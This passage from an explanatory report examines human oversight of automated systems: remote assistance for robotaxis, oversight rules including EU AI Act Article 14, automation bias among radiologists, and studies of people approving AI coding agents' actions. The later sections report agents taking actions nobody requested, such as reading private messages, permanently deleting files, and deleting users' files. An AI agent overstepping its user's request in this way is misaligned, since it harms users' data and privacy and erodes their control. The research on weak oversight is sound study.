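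The calculation for the pool also assumes that calls are unrelated, so it fails when one event affects the whole fleet. The Commissions mentioned flash floods, queues at petrol stations and protests on motorways, and concluded that operators need enough staff for peak demand. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm this. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a sudden rise in requests had created a backlog and the delays had added to congestion.

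A car that may wait eight minutes for a person to respond cannot rely on that person for anything urgent. At 50 kilometres per hour, it would travel 6.7 kilometres in that time. It must therefore be able to avoid collisions, choose a safe place to stop and reach it without help, even if the connection has failed. It must also keep monitoring its surroundings after it stops, because it may be in the way when an ambulance arrives. Stopping at an unlit traffic light may be safe for the passengers, but fifty cars doing so at once can block a district.

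Other machines wait differently. A small drone can hover or land, but only while its battery lasts. A ship at 12 knots covers about 3 kilometres in eight minutes. If it stops its engines, it continues for some distance and then drifts, so its software may have to keep it clear of other vessels throughout the wait.

### Experiments on remote operators

*Introducing ROADS* is among the few recent experiments in which each person handled several road vehicles at once. Its 23 participants helped automated cars past roadworks, with up to four requests open at the same time. They tried three ways of guiding the cars, preferred planning a path, and resolved the fewest requests when they had to guide the car's trajectory. The number of cars a person can help thus depends partly on the controls. The experiment had too few participants and too few simultaneous requests to support a ratio of 1 to 20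 or 1 to 43.

Screen layout seems to affect how fast remote operators work. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* compared a fixed layout with one that showed only the information needed at each stage of a call. Its 36 participants finished their tasks faster with the changing layout, but the researchers did not randomise the order of the two layouts, so practice may explain some or all of the gain. Participants also used a clickable mock-up rather than a real vehicle. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) notes that user studies with full-size vehicles are still scarce. It also cites a survey in which 58 per cent of respondents preferred remote human control to full autonomy in unexpected or ethically complex situations, which is evidence of public trust in remote operators but not of their ability.

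Older experiments on military systems provide more evidence about workload. In 2007 Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had naval personnel redirect between 8 and 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance declined once they were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. In the queue above, an assistant who spends 4 minutes on each call is close to that level, and one who spends 5 is well past it. The threshold comes from one kind of task, but it suggests that long waits and poor decisions would occur together, since both get worse as the assistant has less free time.

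Too little work is also a problem. In an experiment that Cummings and three colleagues published in 2013, people supervised several unmanned vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, and one of them did well by checking the system at regular intervals. This counts against a rule that assistants must watch their screens between calls. If the vehicles can raise their own alerts, people need to be receptive to them, and reading a book may do no harm. But if the vehicles depend on a person to notice trouble, someone who is distracted for half the shift could miss it.

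Swarms have the highest ratios of machines to supervisors. In field exercises that Julie Adams and two colleagues reported in 2024, one commander directed more than 100 ground robots and drones. The commander's workload, estimated from body sensors, exceeded the overload threshold only about 3 per cent of the time. However, the commander gave orders to groups, and a mission could succeed even if some robots failed. A robotaxi company cannot treat a car carrying a passenger as interchangeable with the rest of its fleet.

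### What the rules limit

Governments could limit how many machines one person supervises, the supervisor's workload, or how long a machine waits for an answer, but few limit any of these.

In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows ministers to license companies to run vehicles with nobody in charge on board. The licensed operator will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The Act sets no response time or ratio of vehicles to supervisors. Nor does it mention boredom, inattention, distraction or motion sickness, which the Law Commissions say remote operators report. The Commissions wanted applicants to address such risks in a safety case covering connectivity, equipment, training and rest breaks. While still designing the licence, the Department for Transport invited evidence on transition periods, how many vehicles an assistant should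 support at once, and what working hours the rules should allow.

The Commissions proposed regulating the company more than the individual. They did not recommend a new offence for assistants, because prosecutors could use it to blame overworked or badly equipped staff for the organisation's failings. They also wanted control rooms to be in Great Britain, where regulators could inspect them. Waymo, by contrast, has told the US Senate that some of its assistants work in the Philippines.

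The Law Commission of England and Wales concluded in *Remote driving* that current law neither prohibits nor expressly allows driving a vehicle remotely. Its *Remote driving review* recommends allowing this on public roads only with special permission. According to *Law Commission advice on remote driving*, a summary by the vehicle rental and leasing trade body BVRLA, a company whose drivers cannot see the vehicle directly would first have to submit a safety case, and a licensing system would follow in the long term.

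Germany puts more weight on the individual supervisor. Since 2021 its law has required a "technical supervisor" for self-driving vehicles with no one on board. The supervisor must hold a driving licence, be a qualified engineer or certified technician in a relevant field, and complete a course from the manufacturer. Shi and colleagues explain that the supervisor does not have to watch continuously. The vehicle requests help and proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor can approve it or choose another. The vehicle must not carry out any manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must be able to stop safely by itself. An engineering qualification may help a supervisor understand why a car has stopped, but it does not reduce the number of vehicles waiting for help. Germany has also allowed remote driving since December 2025, under an ordinance limited to five years.

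American federal vehicle standards set no staffing level for robotaxi assistance, and states have filled some of the gap. California's 2026 rules require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and to direct their cars away from an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. These response times protect firefighters and police officers, but they do not limit how long a car stopped at a dark traffic light may wait for an assistant.

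US rules for small drones allow a pilot to fly only one aircraft at a time and require the pilot to keep it in sight, unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which would cap the size of some fleets. For example, a parcel delivery fleet could have at most 100 active aircraft under the simpler of two kinds of approval. A fleet cap limits the total risk, but it doesn't set how many of those drones one person may supervise.

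The International Maritime Organization has written a code for autonomous ships, which it planned to adopt as a voluntary standard in May 2026 and make mandatory from 2032. Under the code, a human master must be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene, but may be ashore. The ship must also have a planned fallback state that it can enter when it can no longer operate within its limits.

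| Rule | Machines per person | Workload or fitness | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British operator licence | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| German technical supervision | No number | Qualifications and training | No number |
| California robotaxi rules | No number | No limit on calls handled | 30 seconds and two minutes, for emergency officials only |
| US small-drone rules | One, unless waived | Pilot must be fit to fly | No number |
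| Maritime code | No number | Left to the operator to justify | No number |

A fixed ratio of cars to assistants is easy to inspect, but it would be too strict for cars that rarely call for help and too lax for cars that call often. It would also give companies no incentive to make cars that need less help. A limit on waiting time follows demand more closely, and a company could meet it by hiring staff, improving its cars or keeping some of them off the road in a storm. But a waiting limit alone would tempt companies to hurry their assistants, who could approve a path within seconds, before they had found the lorry. Regulators would also need to check how often the answers were right and how busy assistants were in the worst hour of the month.

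## Oversight duties in AI law

The European Union's AI Act imposes a general duty of human oversight for "high-risk" AI. According to the National Law Review, this category includes stand-alone systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Both a doctor who reads an X-ray alongside a program's opinion and a recruiter who reviews applications ranked by software are supervising automated systems under this duty.

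### What Article 14 secures

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The article's fourth paragraph lists five things the system must enable an overseer to do.

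| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this secures |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Perception, and the knowledge behind comprehension and projection |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Knowledge of one's own likely mistakes |
| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Comprehension of the output |
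| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Authority to act |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Means to act |

Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms with software that scores how suspicious each one looks. Clause (a) helps her most. If she knows that the software often misses tumours in dense tissue, she can predict where it will fail and look harder there. The driver who trusted the car to follow the cones lacked such knowledge. But the clause also depends on her monitoring for anomalies, which people do badly when anomalies are rare.

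Clause (c) covers the output but not the patient, and the radiologist may know exactly what a score of 80 means and still overlook a shadow that the software has missed. The clause mentions interpretation tools, which might include a coloured map of the area that led to the score. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, warns, based on recent data, that such explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

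The powers in clauses (d) and (e) are useful only to someone who has already noticed an error. A stop button is useful while a machine is still moving, but it does little once recruitment software has sent out rejections, when the power to reverse a decision matters more.

Clause (b) has the weakest wording. It requires the provider to enable the overseer "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output. A paragraph in the manual and an hour of training might satisfy this requirement, even if they do not change what the overseer does.

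### Who must oversee, and from when

Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. Competence supports clauses (a) and (c), and authority makes clause (d) usable. A junior employee who has to justify every override to a manager will probably override less. People who work in AI governance told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that oversight also takes the wisdom to know when to question an algorithm, and that it cannot replace the rest of risk management (*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*).

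Neither article limits how many cases one person may review. A reviewer who has to clear 400 cases in eight hours has an average of 72 seconds for each, however competent they are.

These duties do not bind anyone yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The duties for stand-alone systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, which would include the mammography software, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

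The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. The standards matter a great deal for oversight because Article 14 contains no figures. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), in July 2026 the European Commission still had to issue guidelines on the general requirements for high-risk systems, on risk management and on quality management. None of those guidelines is specifically about oversight, so providers who want to prepare now have to judge for themselves what effective oversight means.

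### Automation bias in medicine

Automation bias is following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission by clearing a suspicious mammogram because the software scored it as harmless, and an error of omission by failing to act on a tumour because the software did not mark it. Errors of omission overlap with automation complacency.

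Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, their experiment is the clearest of its kind. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
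|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, which supports Article 26's competence requirement. But even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong, although they could see the evidence.

The researchers invented the AI product and its suggestions, and its error rate of 30 per cent is high. Software that errs less often might earn more trust and so mislead people more when it does err. The table also compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap reflects the help people got from correct suggestions.

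A radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, avoids this last problem because its participants interpreted each image before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6 points).

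On these figures, the feedback would raise average accuracy unless the AI was wrong in more than about 74 per cent of cases, or 58 per cent for students. A hospital could reasonably adopt such software even though its staff are prone to automation bias. But the improvement comes from the cases where the AI is right. Article 14 relies on the overseer when the AI is wrong, and in those cases the participants did worse with the feedback than without it.

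The participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the feedback. Some designers recommend this step as a remedy, and it may help, but it evidently did not stop people from abandoning correct answers.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern in a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Participants were ten times as likely to make an accurate decision with correct AI support, but incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since accuracy could rise tenfold only if it started at 10% or less.

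Warning people does not reliably solve the problem. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. The warning may have prevented some errors, but it was more specific than clause (b) requires, because it concerned a flaw in this system rather than a general human tendency.

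A more promising approach is to make the output easier to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an algorithm when they find its answer hard to verify independently. A radiologist can check software's finding more easily if it shows last year's mammogram next to this year's than if it gives only a score.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying someone in a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

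A second verifier adds less when both verifiers tend to make the same mistake. Face recognition software often confuses two people because they look alike, and the likeness may well mislead both verifiers too. Both also know which face the software chose, which could sway them the same way. A better check would show each verifier several similar faces without marking the software's choice, and see whether they picked the same one.

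The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the people with the most to lose from an error may get only the ordinary safeguards.

### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world that call for such oversight. They cover decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial or investigate a family for child neglect. He found that the documents seldom cite evidence that oversight works, and concluded from the research that people cannot reliably do what the policies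 require.

Green's more original point is that a government agency can defend an error-prone algorithm, which it could not defend on its merits, by promising that a human will check every decision. The promise creates a "false sense of security", and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who approved the decision. This puts the employee in the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

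An invented example shows how the promise of human review can lead to more errors. Caseworkers decide 10,000 benefit claims a year and get 800 wrong. New software would get 1,200 wrong, but the agency expects reviewers to catch 80 per cent of these errors, which would leave 240. If the reviewers catch only 20 per cent, 960 wrong decisions remain, and the agency has increased its errors while believing it has cut them by more than two-thirds. The reviewers would have to catch a third of the software's errors to match the old system, and more than that if they also overturned correct decisions.

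Green's argument depends on circumstances, because weak oversight is harmful mainly when it persuades someone to use a system they would otherwise have rejected. If the agency in the example would have adopted the software anyway, reviewers who catch 20 per cent of its errors prevent 240 wrong decisions.

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's evidence counts only against careless oversight, because people do this kind of work well when an organisation trains them, gives them time and tests them. The airport screeners described earlier found most of the prohibited items in covert tests, although real threats are rare. In the complacency experiments, people who had no other task caught the automation's failures very efficiently.

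This reply works best where the overseer can check the answer. A baggage screener can open the bag, but a judge who sees a risk score cannot check whether the defendant will reoffend, and so has no obvious way to tell whether the score is wrong. Bainbridge saw the same problem in asking operators to approve a computer's decisions. More training and time may improve the overseer's reasoning about such predictions without enabling them to catch errors.

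Green does not want to abolish oversight, but proposes that agencies publish a written justification of why an algorithm is suitable, with empirical evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. He therefore agrees with the defenders of tested oversight that evidence is needed. The AI Act is further from Green's position, because Article 14 assumes that people can effectively oversee a well-designed system.

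### People who approve what software agents do

The largest recent body of data on human approval comes from programmers who use coding agents, which are AI programs that write code and also act on the user's computer, for example by running commands or deleting files. Many agents ask for permission before such actions. Article 14 will generally not apply to these approvals because the AI Act does not list software development as a high-risk use, but the programmers are still in the position the article describes, with full authority to refuse.

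Users of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users have stopped reading them.

In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, partway through a coding session, researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

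The decline resembles the one in Mackworth's experiments, but it follows the number of requests as well as the time on watch. The rarity of dangerous requests probably contributes too, as in other searches for rare targets. But Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared, so testers who worked fast and carelessly may be over-represented among those who saw it late. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most human approvals in its own product with an automated check, so an independent group should repeat the experiment.

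In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action separately approved 40.3 per cent of these seven. Most of them approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Excluding that call, they still approved 32 per cent, including reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

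Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions referred to them. Participants still reported high control under every arrangement, which made their self-ratings a poor guide to the control they exercised, much as SART scores are a poor guide to awareness. Yan did not assign everyone in the second group at random, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the finding that people in both approved many actions nobody had requested.

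Some requests are hard to judge even for a careful reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A user who sees only the command perceives it without comprehending its effect, and cannot project which files will disappear.

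Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, and the difference from other developers was not statistically significant. Although 83 per cent of those surveyed reported a lighter workload with agents, 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

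Developers who knew about the risks did not review agents' actions more closely either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey gives no evidence that awareness alone makes people more careful, but it relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits and cannot show that awareness causes the laxer review.

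Approval may also reveal little about what users want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They found that how closely people look depends on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

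Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

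That interpretation is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of vigilance. In about a third of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can interrupt often for such reasons and still miss a dangerous command. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start.

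On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The user only has to be receptive to these questions, as a driver must be to a transition demand. But they offer no protection when the agent has misunderstood the task and does not ask.

Users reject more when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans presented for their approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted, so the two rates do not measure the same thing. Still, a designer who can ask for a person's attention only a few times an hour should ask about plans and irreversible actions rather than every command.

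### A duty to be aware or a test of what people catch

A law can require overseers to be aware of automation bias, or it can require the organisation to show that its overseers catch errors. An awareness requirement costs little to meet and applies to any system. But an inspector can verify only that the overseer attended training, and the chest X-ray experiment suggests that people can follow a system they know is unreliable.

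A deployer can measure the result directly by planting known errors in the overseer's normal work and counting how many the overseer catches. Planted errors are dangerous in a moving car, but they suit most office and hospital software. Anthropic changed only the text of a request, so approving it did no harm. A bank could insert a fictitious loan application. A hospital could add an old mammogram with a known diagnosis and a false score, then withdraw it before anyone acted on the result.

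A fair test would also count how often overseers reject correct output, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. It would place some errors late in a shift, when a catch rate of 17 per cent can fall to 5. It would also need enough errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. An overseer who catches 80 of 100 planted errors probably has a true catch rate between 71 and 87 per cent, but for one who catches 10 of 12, the range is 55 to 95 per cent.

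Such tests could build on simulations that researchers already run. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) set out to measure the diagnostic benefit of an AI assistant and doctors' overreliance on it before any clinic used it. At least one of the three works for an AI company, so a regulator would also want independent tests. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 intensive care doctors each spent about an hour in a simulated ward, which suggests that even senior staff can find the time.

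Article 14 does not expressly require tests like these, but its first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a standards body or a court could interpret that word as requiring evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses this question.

Tests that use planted errors may overstate how well overseers catch new ones, because planted errors resemble errors that someone has already thought of. Likewise, airport screeners found false images more often than real items. A single pass mark would also make little sense, because the number of errors left after review depends on how often the system is wrong. Overseers who catch half of a system's errors leave one error in 2,000 cases if the system is wrong once in 1,000, but one in 20 if it is wrong once in ten. A regulator should therefore limit the errors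 that remain after review. If a test finds more than that limit, the regulator should require the deployer to reduce the overseers' caseload, improve the system or stop using it.
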